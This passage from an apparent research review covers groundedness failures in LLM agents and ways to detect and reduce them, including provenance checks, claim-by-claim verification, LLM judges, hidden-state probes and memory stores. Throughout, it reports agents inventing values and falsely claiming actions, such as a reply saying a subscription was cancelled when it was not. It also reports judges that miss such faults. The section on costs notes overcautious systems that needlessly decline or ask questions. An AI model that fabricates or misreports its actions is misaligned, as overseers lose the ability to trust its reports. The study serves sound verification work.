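| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | 11% |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 8 | 8% |
| Fault in a tool or its interface | 7 | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 | 1% |

Groundedness failures (fabrications and misread or dropped observations) started the failure in 35 of the 95 runs. The mix varied greatly by system, with fabrications starting 39% of CaptainAgent's failures but only 7% of Magentic-One's.

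In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, so detecting it then would have left most of the run to correct it. Fabrications took a median of 5 steps to reach the failing output, and misread observations took 8.5.

In 68 of the 95 runs, an observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued as before. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded to some problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the faulty state. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

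The choice of runs explains part of this result. All 95 runs failed, and Claude traced the error that lasted to the end, so the count mostly excludes errors that agents caught and repaired. In 11 runs, human annotators had marked an earlier step as decisive than the one Claude chose, and in most of these the agents later repaired the error at that earlier step. The study also doesn't show how often successful runs contain similar contradictions, which we would need to know to predict how often a detector would raise false alarms.

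Claude also judged which checks could have caught each failure, though no human has verified its labels. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures. Tracing stored facts to their sources could have caught only 38%, but Claude rated it the most direct remedy more often than any other check, mainly for fabrications. Wang and colleagues didn't try any of these checks, and a judge with access to the evidence might overlook it, just as the agents did.

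Before deciding which agent made a false statement, an investigator should check that an agent made it. A text search of all 58 Magentic-One runs in the Who&When collection showed that 26 ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the directing agent. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators attributed 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the directing agent.

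### Tracing each value to its source

A provenance check asks where each tool-call parameter came from. Ordinary software can do this while the agent runs:

1. Start a list of known values from the instructions, the user's messages and the tools' documentation.
2. After each successful call, add the values it returned and note what each one belongs to, such as a particular customer or ticket.
3. Before the next call runs, look up its parameters in the list.
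4. If a parameter is missing, try permitted conversions, such as another date format or the sum of listed prices.
5. Flag any parameter that still has no source.

The list should leave out the agent's own remarks, which aren't part of the record. It should also leave out error messages. If the agent searches for an invented email address and the search fails with "no customer has this email address", the message may repeat the address and make it look genuine the next time the agent uses it.

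In Kimi K2 Turbo's wrong-year search, the user asked for 25 to 31 August 2025 and Kimi searched the same dates in 2024. Neither date in the call appears in the request, so the check finds no source for them and flags both. If earlier results had included orders from 25 and 31 August 2024, both dates would have had a source and the search would have passed. A checker that compares only years is weaker still, because any mention of 2024 would let the search pass.

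The email address that Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented is easy to detect because it appears nowhere in the record, so the check would have flagged it before the search ran. But if Claude had used another customer's real address, a plain lookup would have found it and not flagged it. To catch that mistake, the software also has to check that the address belongs to the same customer as the order.

The check misses Claude's mislabelled tickets entirely, because the mistake was in the final answer and not in a tool call.

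Most false alarms come from values the agent calculated. In the earlier example of a request for last week's orders, the right range was 29 December to 4 January, but neither date appeared in the user's message. Unless the software repeats the calculation, it will flag a correct search. But each type of calculation it allows also gives an invented value another way to match. If the software accepts the sum of any listed prices, for instance, a long enough list will produce matches for many invented amounts.

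*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a checker of this kind on a simulated refund desk. A script that followed the desk's rules exactly produced 100 correct runs. A program then made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault, by changing one thing in a correct run. The checker caught all 50 runs in which the agent requested the refund policy for a made-up product code, and it flagged none of the correct runs. However, the script copied its values exactly, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the checker would raise for an agent that calculates or rephrases values.

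The checker also applied rules about the sequence of steps and the size of refunds, but it missed two kinds of fault completely. In one, the agent used the wrong tool with a genuine order number, looking up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. In the other, the agent added an invented promise to its reply, and no rule examined the reply.

### Comparing the agent's actions with the environment

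*Agent-Diff* compares database states, which catches wrong actions, such as deleting the wrong file. The comparison can't catch a false report, because a message to the user doesn't change the database. It would also miss Kimi's and Claude's three errors, since they occurred in searches and answers. The method needs a list of the correct changes. A tester can write this list in advance, but a company running the agent on real requests usually doesn't have one.

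Software can check some facts about the environment without knowing the right outcome. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, did this for coding agents. Their detector works out what a proposed call takes for granted, such as that a certain file exists or that a certain module can be imported. It then inspects the live system without changing anything. If *φ(a)* is the set of conditions that action *a* relies on and *s* is the current state, the detector flags the call when

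*{p ∈ φ(a) : p is false in s} ≠ ∅*.

In one example, an agent tried to import "textual.src" although the folder path was "src/textual". The detector can report the mismatch before the command runs. If it can't determine whether a condition holds, it allows the call.

The researchers examined 4,398 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent and found at least one such mistake in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. More than 85% of the mistaken calls involved files or Python names, which software can look up directly.

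On 2,508 human-labelled actions, 94.0% of *StateMirror*'s alarms were correct. Its F1 score was 0.817, which implies it found about 72% of the mistaken calls. The best LLM judge had an F1 score of 0.604 and took a median of 17.7 seconds per action, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for *StateMirror*. The test actions came from failed runs, and the researchers found candidates by searching for error messages. Mistaken calls were therefore probably more common in the test than in everyday use, where a larger share of the alarms would be false.

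*StateMirror* will flag a call that relies on outdated documentation but pass a filename that the agent guessed correctly, so it isn't quite a test of groundedness. A provenance check would catch the guess but miss the outdated documentation.

### Checking the answer claim by claim

Catching Claude's mislabelled tickets requires a comparison between the final answer and the observations:

1. Split the answer into statements that can be checked separately, such as "ticket 6 has high priority".
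2. For each statement, find the observations about the same thing. For ticket 6, that means its own row in the search results and not any row containing "high".
3. Decide whether the observations support the statement, contradict it or leave it open.
4. If the statement describes something the agent did, look for the tool call and its result.
5. Compare the statements with each other.

The search results contradict both "high priority" labels in Claude's answer. Comparing Claude's statements with each other also shows that it gave the same two tickets two different priorities.

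Kimi's answer gave the year as 2025, but the dates in its search call contradict that. A check can detect the mismatch if the log includes those dates. If the log kept only the names of the tools, the check would have to rely on the dates of the returned orders, and it would have nothing to compare if there were none.

The invented email address is out of reach here. Claude recovered from that mistake, so its answer may have contained no false statement.

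| Check | Kimi searches the wrong year | Claude invents an email address | Claude mislabels tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance of parameters | Flags the dates, unless they occur elsewhere in the record | Flags the address | Misses it |
| Comparison of database states | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Claim by claim | Flags the year, if the log includes the search dates | Misses it | Flags both labels |
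| LLM judge with the full run | Has the evidence | Has the evidence | Has the evidence |

The table shows what each procedure would do with these cases. Nobody has run all four on them.

Deciding whether an observation supports a statement is harder than finding a value in a list. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of a statement that an account exceeded a limit. The statement and the record can contain the same account and two numbers even if the balance was below the limit, so a checker that only matches numbers would miss the error. A checker that looks for matching words will raise a false alarm if the record has "status: shipped" and the agent writes that the parcel is on its way.

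Khatchadourian defines an answer's score as the share of its checkable claims that the evidence supports:

*F = supported claims / checkable claims*

Calculating this score requires deciding how to split the answer into claims, how much rounding to allow, whether several observations can jointly support a claim, and how to treat claims that nobody can settle. An answer with no checkable claims should get no score, because otherwise an agent could score perfectly by saying nothing definite.

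The log also has to include the evidence for the agent's answers. In Khatchadourian's own experiments with financial agents, the test software rewrote some logs and left their lists of tool results empty, so nobody could check whether the evidence supported the answers in those logs.

### Claims in research reports

Because research agents cite their sources, checkers can distinguish misattributed claims from fabricated ones. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) check each claim in a report against the documents it cites and, if those don't support it, against everything the agent retrieved. They classify a claim as misattributed if only an uncited document supports it, and as fabricated if nothing does. To save compute, a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another does the checking first, with a language model as backup.

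Six research agents attempted the 100 difficult questions in DeepHalluBench. The table shows the share of all claims with each fault, including claims the agents made before their final answers.

| Agent | Fabricated | Misattributed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% |

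These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The researchers chose 75 of the questions because two other agents had done especially badly on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer.

The checker also makes mistakes. It was right about 95.2% of claims in FEVER, a standard fact-checking test, and 87.3% in SciFact-Open, which uses scientific claims. At the same error rates here, it would misjudge between 5 and 13 claims in every hundred, about as many as the agents appear to have fabricated. The differences between the agents are even smaller, so the ranking isn't very reliable. Zhan and colleagues refined the checker using 20 runs that two people had labelled by hand, but they don't give an error rate for the final version on research reports.

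### Judges that see the answer and judges that see the run

An LLM judge can trace a parameter, compare a claim with an observation and recognise a paraphrase in one reading, without needing fixed rules. How well it does this depends on the information and instructions it is given.

Mohammadi compared several judges on the refund desk. One Qwen2.5-14B judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply. Another saw the full run and had instructions to check every step. A third judge had the same instructions but used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

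| Judge | Runs with an invented product code flagged | Runs with an invented promise flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, request and reply only | 34% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, every step | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, every step | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The reply-only judge appears to catch a third of the invented product codes. But inventing the code didn't change the reply, so the judge received exactly the same text for the faulty run as for the correct run it came from. It flagged both or neither. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the correct originals:

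*Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged*

For the invented codes, Δ is 0 for the reply-only judge and 1 for the Qwen judge that saw every step. The small Llama judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It caught nearly every fault, but it flagged correct runs just as often, so its flags did not help distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

The full-run judge missed most of the invented promises. In one case the agent followed the procedure and then added, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order," though no subscription appeared in the run. The judge approved all six steps and passed the run with 92% confidence. It caught one promise, an apology voucher, in 8 of 8 cases, but caught the other three promises in only 1 of 42. Taking a majority vote of three judgments didn't help, because the judge usually made the same mistake each time. A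 separate check of each claim in the reply looks like a sensible addition, though Mohammadi didn't test one.

Detection depended on the judge's instructions as well as its access to the steps. When the Qwen judge was given every step but told to assess only the reply, it flagged 32 of the 50 invented product codes instead of all 50.

A low false-alarm rate is especially important when most runs are correct. If a share *b* of runs is faulty, and the judge flags a share *r* of the faulty runs and *f* of the correct ones, the share of its alarms that are right is

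*br / (br + (1 − b)f)*.

If 5% of runs were faulty, only about 9% of the reply-only judge's alarms would be right. The full-run judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, about 55% of its alarms would be right.

Real errors may also be harder to catch than planted ones. When Qwen2.5-14B did the refund work itself, the rule-based checker found problems in 13 of 60 runs, all cases of stopping too early. The judge told to check every step flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted cases of stopping early. All these results come from two small models on one simulated desk, so stronger judges may well do better.

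### Finding the step where it went wrong

To fix an agent, a developer needs to know which step caused the failure. *AgentHallu* tests whether a judge, given a full run, can tell if it contains a hallucination and, if so, which step was responsible. Its hallucinated runs include some that failed because of reasoning errors.

Liu, Yang and colleagues tested 13 models on the 693 runs. The table shows how often the five proprietary models named the right step in a hallucinated run.

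| Judge | All hallucinated runs | Tool-use errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.0% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5 | 32.7% | 4.9% |
| Average of these five | 35.7% | 11.6% |
| Random choice | 8.7% | 7.2% |

The 11.6% for tool-use errors in the paper's summary is the average of the five models, though it appears right after Gemini 2.5 Pro is named and could be mistaken for that model's score. The best score was Claude Sonnet 4.5's 19.4%. The eight open models averaged 10.9% overall, barely better than chance.

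All these scores would be higher on an ordinary mix of runs, because the researchers removed every run on which four judges fully agreed. The four judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested. The filter probably removed many of their successes, which makes comparisons with the other models less fair.

Human annotators agreed on the responsible step more often in tool-use tasks than in any others, so ambiguous labels probably don't explain the judges' poor results there. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that judges have trouble tracking the state of the environment through a series of calls. If so, judges have the same weakness as the agents they check. Longer runs were also harder to judge. GPT-5 found the right step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and 23.9% of those with eleven or more.

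GPT-5's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it was shown the run one step at a time and had to decide after each step whether a hallucination had occurred. Token use rose from about 7,400 to 25,500 per run. GPT-5 also became slightly worse at telling whether a run contained any hallucination, perhaps because it could no longer consider the whole run before deciding.

Newer judges still have trouble locating failures in long searches. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs from research agents, averaging 73 messages and 65,000 tokens. Experts marked the step where each failure became established, its cause and a suitable repair. Using four existing methods, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 found the exact step in 23% to 39% of runs.

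*SearchAuditor* has one model examine each run in three ways. It reads the run as a whole, works backwards from requirements that the answer failed to meet, and works forwards through the agent's decisions. It then compares the three reports with the original messages and chooses the step and cause of the failure. With GPT-5.5, this found the exact step in 44.9% of runs. It got the approximate step, the cause and the repair all correct in 32.3%, against 26.6% for the best existing method. In a smaller test, replacing the final comparison with a majority vote among the reports lowered accuracy on the exact step from 49.0% to 44.3%, which suggests that checking the original messages is more reliable than relying on agreement between the reports.

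These scores aren't directly comparable with those from *AgentHallu*, because these runs are longer and come from different tasks. Both tests also make detection easier, because every *SearchAuditor* run is known to have failed and *AgentHallu*'s step scores cover only hallucinated runs. Neither set of scores therefore includes false alarms on good runs. One expert labeled each *SearchAuditor* run, starting from a language model's suggestions.

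The repairs that *SearchAuditor* proposes can be tested without relying on the labels. When the researchers resumed Kimi K2.6's failed runs from the step *SearchAuditor* identified and added its proposed repair, 17.4% reached the right answer. Restarting from scratch fixed 9.4%, and a general hint to reconsider, placed at the same step, fixed 5.6%. The diagnosis therefore contained useful information beyond the location of the error.

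In 25% of the failed searches, the correct answer appeared word for word in the text the agent had retrieved, which is also consistent with what Wang and colleagues found. A detector could find the answer there without searching further, but it would still have to recognise which of the many retrieved statements was the answer.

### Signals inside the model

While a model writes a tool call, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations from calls already labelled right or wrong. If *z* is the list of activations, a linear probe estimates the probability that the call is wrong as

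*P(wrong) = σ(w · z + b)*,

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and *σ* turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe needs no second model and adds almost no delay.

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy et al., 2026) tested probes for detecting wrong tool calls on 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using 750 short requests for each. It measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Most probes scored above 0.80 on the models that called tools reliably enough to be included. The errors included plausible but wrong values of the correct type, which a schema can't catch.

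Probes did better on larger models and when they read the middle to late layers. Many also scored above 0.75 on error types left out of their training. This suggests they had learned something common to different kinds of wrong calls.

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Classifiers trained on the last layer of three small models were right about 86% of calls for GPT-OSS-20B, 74% for Qwen-7B and 73% for Llama 3.1 8B. Running the request three times and checking whether the calls agreed was right 94% to 95% of the time, though it took more computation.

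Even those accuracy figures may be misleading. The published results for repeated runs imply that only about 11% of Qwen-7B's calls were wrong. If the classifier was tested on the same mix of correct and incorrect calls, a detector that never flagged an error would have been right about 89% of the time, which is more often than the classifier was.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, used tasks with several steps. On ordinary tasks, with nobody trying to mislead the agent, probes on three small models scored between 0.62 and 0.70. A simpler signal scored between 0.72 and 0.80. This was the model's average uncertainty about each token of the call, or entropy:

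*H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives to the *i*-th possible next token. The differences on ordinary tasks were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that entropy is better than the probe, but it gives no reason to prefer the probe.

The two studies may disagree partly because they read the model's activations at different points. Yeats and colleagues read them at the end of the call, after the model had written every value. Bhandari and Lingthep read them just before the call began, and only from the last layer. The models and tasks also differed, so a fair test would read activations from the same calls at both points and from the same layers.

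All three studies labelled calls by comparing them with a reference answer. A probe trained this way estimates whether a call is wrong, not whether its values have a source. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which most companies that use a proprietary model over the internet don't have. Yeats and colleagues tested only single requests with clear tool definitions, so their results don't show whether a probe would detect that an agent had lost track of a customer's details 200 steps earlier.

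## What reduces these failures?

Detecting an ungrounded step helps only if it leads to a correction or prevents another ungrounded step. Some remedies target a single failure, for example by adding a note that a date has passed or by restricting an order field to numbers the agent has already retrieved. Broader remedies change how the model is trained, store its facts outside its own text, or check its work before it acts or answers. Several of these have raised success rates, but few experiments measured groundedness separately from success.

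### Training on whole jobs

Mehta and colleagues trained an agent in the simulated computer shop where Kimi K2 Turbo had searched the wrong year. They used reinforcement learning on GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, with 1,000 tasks for training and 150 held back for testing:

1. The model attempted each task 16 times, each time in its own copy of the shop.
2. An LLM judge compared the final response with a rubric, a list of criteria that experts had written for the task. One criterion might require the response to point out that a power supply is too weak for a graphics card.
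3. The reward was the share of criteria that the response met.
4. Training made the model more likely to repeat attempts that scored above the average of the 16, and less likely to repeat those that scored below it.

After one pass through the training tasks, GLM 4.6 passed 36.76% of the 150 held-out tasks, up from 25.37%, or about 17 more tasks. That was above Claude Opus 4.5 (33.49%) and about level with GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort (36.86%). The model also improved on tests it hadn't trained on. For example, its score on the retail tasks of tau2-bench rose from 68.7% to 76.1%.

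A rubric that grades the final answer can penalise an ungrounded step if the step makes the answer wrong. Suppose the rubric for the earlier report on ten tickets has four criteria: the report names the eight open tickets, lists the right three as high priority, lists the right five as normal, and states correctly whether anyone has replied. A report that moves ticket 6 to the high list fails two criteria and scores 0.5. But an agent that invents an email address, recovers and writes a correct report scores 1, so the reward doesn't discourage the invention. An extra false claim in the report also doesn't lower the score unless a criterion covers it. To penalise the invented address, the rubric would need a criterion such as "every customer lookup uses an address from the record", and the judge would have to read the tool calls.

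The experiment doesn't show that groundedness improved. Mehta and colleagues didn't count wrong dates or invented values before and after training, and better planning alone would also let an agent pass more tasks. The most relevant evidence is one example, in which the models were asked for orders placed within 30 days after a support ticket. The original model compared the dates inconsistently, while the trained one compared them explicitly and kept to the right period. On Toolathlon, a test of long tasks across many applications, the average number of turns rose from 27.9 to 33.2 after training. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the trained model was verifying more of its work, but it may just have searched more.

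### When grading rewards a guess

Training can also encourage models to make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know".

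The Corecraft reward has a similar gap. A wrong value and an honest "I couldn't find it" both fail the criterion that requires the value, so the reward doesn't favor the honest answer unless the experts also wrote a criterion for it.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t/(1 − t)* points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats "I don't know" when

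*p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0*,

which simplifies to *p > t*. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. (The paper gives the penalty as two, but its formula gives three.) A model that is 60% sure would expect *0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6* points and should decline. One that is 90% sure would expect 0.6 and should answer.

An agent can often look the value up instead, and the same calculation extends to that choice. If a lookup always finds the right value and costs *c* points, it beats a guess when

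*c < (1 − p)(1 + L)*,

where *L* is the penalty for a mistake. For an agent that is 90% sure, the highest cost worth paying rises from 0.1 points with no penalty to 0.4 with a penalty of three. Penalising errors should therefore encourage lookups as well as refusals.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard looks worthwhile. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 4,326 factual questions. With the safeguard, each model answered twice and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. Without the safeguard, all four models scored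 below zero at penalties of three and nine, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

This shows which behaviour a scoring rule favours, but not what a model learns from it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested that more directly by rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. A moderate reward cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The result supports the argument about incentives, but the tests used questions such as mathematics problems, not tool calls. An agent that learns to decline a hard question may still make up an address for a required email field.

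### Storing an update isn't the same as using it

A harness can keep the current facts in a structured store, update them as observations arrive, and show them to the model before each decision. The model then doesn't have to work out the current state from a long history. This works only if the harness removes outdated facts from the store and the model acts on the updated ones.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested both with 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier fact obsolete without contradicting it. In one, a user cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. Each scenario has three questions:

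- Does the user still cycle to work?
- Since the user rides every day, can you make a bicycle maintenance plan?
- Can you suggest a commute for this week?

The last question mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg, so the agent has to apply the change unprompted. The table gives two figures for each question, the first for conflicts about one fact, such as two home cities, and the second for knock-on conflicts, such as the broken leg.

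| System | Recognises the outdated fact | Rejects a question that assumes it | Applies the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Ordinary memory software helped little. Chao and colleagues tested five existing systems. On questions that require applying a change, the best of them, LightMem, retrieved the new evidence in 67.8% of cases, but the agent still failed in 78.6% of the cases where that evidence was retrieved. LightMem usually kept the old fact alongside the new one. When new evidence arrived, the matching old entry was among the top three related memories 60.5% of the time, but LightMem flagged only 3.3% of these old entries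 for an update.

When a new fact arrives, CUPMem, the researchers' own store, uses a language model to decide whether to keep each affected entry, mark it stale, replace it or mark it unresolved. It also searches related areas, so news of an injury can prompt it to check entries about commuting. CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the model applied the new fact in only 32% and 43% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro applied new facts more often without any store, which suggests that the remaining problem is largely how the model uses the facts.

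*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu et al., 2026) found the same problem in a test that ruled out retrieval failure. The test gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions about past conversations, with all the necessary evidence in the prompt. The model failed 36, and judges from two model families agreed that in 16 of these it had used an outdated or incomplete version of a fact in the prompt.

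Their own store, StateMem, records which facts depend on which. For the customer whose computer arrived on 13 November, with 21 days to return it, the store would hold the delivery date, the deadline of 4 December and a link between them. If the carrier corrects the delivery date to 15 November, the harness retires the old date. Ordinary code then follows the link and flags the deadline for rechecking, and the model works out the new deadline, 6 December.

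On the researchers' own benchmark for this problem, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of questions correctly with the full transcript, 20.5% with the best competing method and 36.3% with StateMem. Marking old facts as superseded contributed most to the improvement. Following the links had mixed effects. In long conversations where an earlier decision was still valid, it lowered accuracy by 12.5 points because the agent discarded that decision. DeepSeek's overall score was slightly higher without the links, at 37.3%.

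A simpler method worked better when the transcript fitted in the context window. Before answering, the model wrote out the history of each value the question touched, with turn numbers, and applied rules such as "later supersedes earlier". On 60 scenarios, DeepSeek with the memory system Mem0 scored 28.3% without notes and 71.7% with these value histories. It scored 56.7% with general notes of the same length, so about two thirds of the gain came from simply taking notes on the question. A summary written without seeing the question did worse than no notes, which suggests that compaction can hurt accuracy. The method resembles the rules the researchers used to build their trick questions, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. On an existing benchmark, DeepSeek's scores with value histories ranged from 5 points below to 5 points above its scores with general notes.

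### Dependencies that a draft doesn't state

An answer can rely on an outdated fact without mentioning it. If a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, a list of weekend outings near Seattle may never state that the user lives there, so a checker that goes through the draft claim by claim has nothing to flag.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, therefore check in the other direction. They define a draft *d* as depending on a fact if changing that fact would change the substance of the draft. Let *Dep(d)* be all such facts, *Stated(d)* the ones the draft mentions, and *C* the facts that have changed. Since

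*Stated(d) ⊆ Dep(d)*,

a claim-by-claim check can miss part of *Dep(d)*. Their system takes each fact in *C* and asks whether the draft fits its current value. When GPT-5.5 checked only the premises it could extract from the draft, it caught 88% of stale ones if the question asked about the old fact directly, but 38% if the question was open-ended. This kind of check would also suit the outdated advice about the medical check-up.

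Ordinary code first checks that each claimed change is supported by quotations from real entries and that the new entry is later than the old one. If the answer depends on an outdated value, the system rewrites the answer with the current one. If the current value is unclear, the system answers and asks the user to confirm. On *STALE*, answers from Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.5% before any audit, 68.6% with an earlier version of the system and 73.6% with the final version. A control with the same evidence and number of calls, but no tracking of changes, scored 69.2%, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the final version's improvement over the earlier one. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the final system brought no gain.

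The code checks sources and dates but not meaning. In a test with planted errors, it rejected all 900 proposed changes with faulty sources, order or reasoning paths. It accepted all 290 in which the sources were real and in order but the later fact didn't replace the earlier one.

### Checking the environment and the run

The most direct check before acting is to reread the relevant part of the environment. An agent about to cancel an order can first retrieve the order and compare its customer, item and status with the request. The new observation also replaces any stale copy in the record.

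*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that such feedback matters. The study covered 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal use and science, with human labels for the first mistake in each. After a first mistake, agents failed the task in 69.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. They noticed it without an error message in only about one run in seven.

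Software agents overlooked their mistakes 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks, while terminal agents usually noticed theirs and solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback, because a failing test exposes a software error and then confirms the repair when it passes. They call the comparison directional, and the tasks differ in other ways. The figures also cover bad plans, not just groundedness failures.

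A separate verifier can help if it reads the evidence. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a verifier that sees only the ending or the agent's summary has little information for detecting the failure. If agents write "the refund went through" equally often after real and imaginary refunds, even a very capable verifier can't use that sentence to distinguish them. The refund-desk judge that saw only the reply had the same problem with invented product codes.

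Models also struggle to locate errors when they have access to the full run. Rahman and colleagues asked six large models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best found the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. GPT-5.5 detected 82% of failed software runs and Claude Opus 4.6 detected 32%, but about two in five of GPT-5.5's alarms were false.

The researchers then trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, to label every step as correct or wrong. For failed runs, the main part of its reward was

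*R = (share of correct steps accepted) × (share of wrong steps flagged)*.

With the product, a verifier that accepts everything or flags everything scores zero, whereas an average would give 0.5 to one that accepts everything. Scout located first mistakes better than the large models did, including in science tasks, which it hadn't trained on.

To test Scout's practical value, the researchers had it choose the best of several finished runs. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software benchmark. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the selector, success on Terminal-Bench was 84.3%, or about five fewer tasks out of 89 than with Scout. The method requires several runs per task, about five on Terminal-Bench, and it can't undo actions taken during those runs, such as sending an email. Rahman and colleagues suggest using Scout to stop mistakes during a run, but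 they didn't test that.

### Repairing a false belief

Retrying an action doesn't help if the belief behind it is wrong, as it was in many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. For the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sending its question again wouldn't have restored the name or reached the right colleague. A full repair would take more steps:

1. Find the earliest unsupported value or action, which here is the new account name.
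2. Put the correct fact in the state store: Alex Turner is a colleague, not the owner of this account.
3. Find what depended on the error, such as the agent's belief that it was waiting for a useful reply.
4. Undo the effects outside the agent by restoring the account name and telling the other colleague to ignore the question.
5. Continue from before the mistake, with the correction in the prompt.

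None of these studies tested the whole sequence. Liang and colleagues rescued more runs by resuming searches with the error and its repair named than by starting again, which supports naming both.

### Costs and side effects

Checks take time and money. Sun and He's system costs about $0.34 per three-question scenario and adds a mean delay of about five seconds. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a separate memory agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, that takes an extra turn at every step of the main agent's run.

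Cautious agents also refuse or ask questions when they don't need to. In a 50-item test, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combined an instruction to abstain with a separate mechanism that enforced it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave no made-up answers, but declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The instruction alone produced both results. In Sun and He's tests on examples with no conflict, the full system rewrote 80% of answers, mostly to add a question for the user. Three judge models rated 56% to 94% of those questions unnecessary. A version that only made repairs rewrote 3% of answers and still scored 72.3% on *STALE*, so it is the better choice where extra questions are a burden.

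Some remedies replace one error with another. StateMem's links caused agents to drop valid decisions, and a note that an appointment had passed led some agents to write as if the user had attended it. A weak auditor can also make answers less accurate. In Sun and He's experiments, accuracy on one set of ordinary questions fell from 81.6% to 57.9% when GPT-4o mini was the auditor.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what the action could damage. Suppose a share *b* of actions is faulty, the check catches a share *r* of those and wrongly stops a share *f* of the good ones. If a faulty action does harm *H*, a needless stop costs *q* and running the check costs *k*, the check pays when

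*b·r·H > k + (1 − b)·f·q*.

If *b* = 2%, *r* = 80%, *f* = 5% and *q* = 1, and the overhead of running the check is ignored, then checking a cancellation that would do 100 units of harm has a benefit of 1.6 and a downside of about 0.05. For a search that would do one unit of harm, the benefit is only 0.016, which is less than the downside, so the check isn't worth it. This favours strict checks before payments, deletions and messages, and light ones before searches. But a search that returns the wrong year's orders without an error can do as much harm as a bad cancellation if someone relies on the answer.

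### Which remedy reaches which failure

The table compares the remedies by how they work. No experiment has tested them all on the same three failures.

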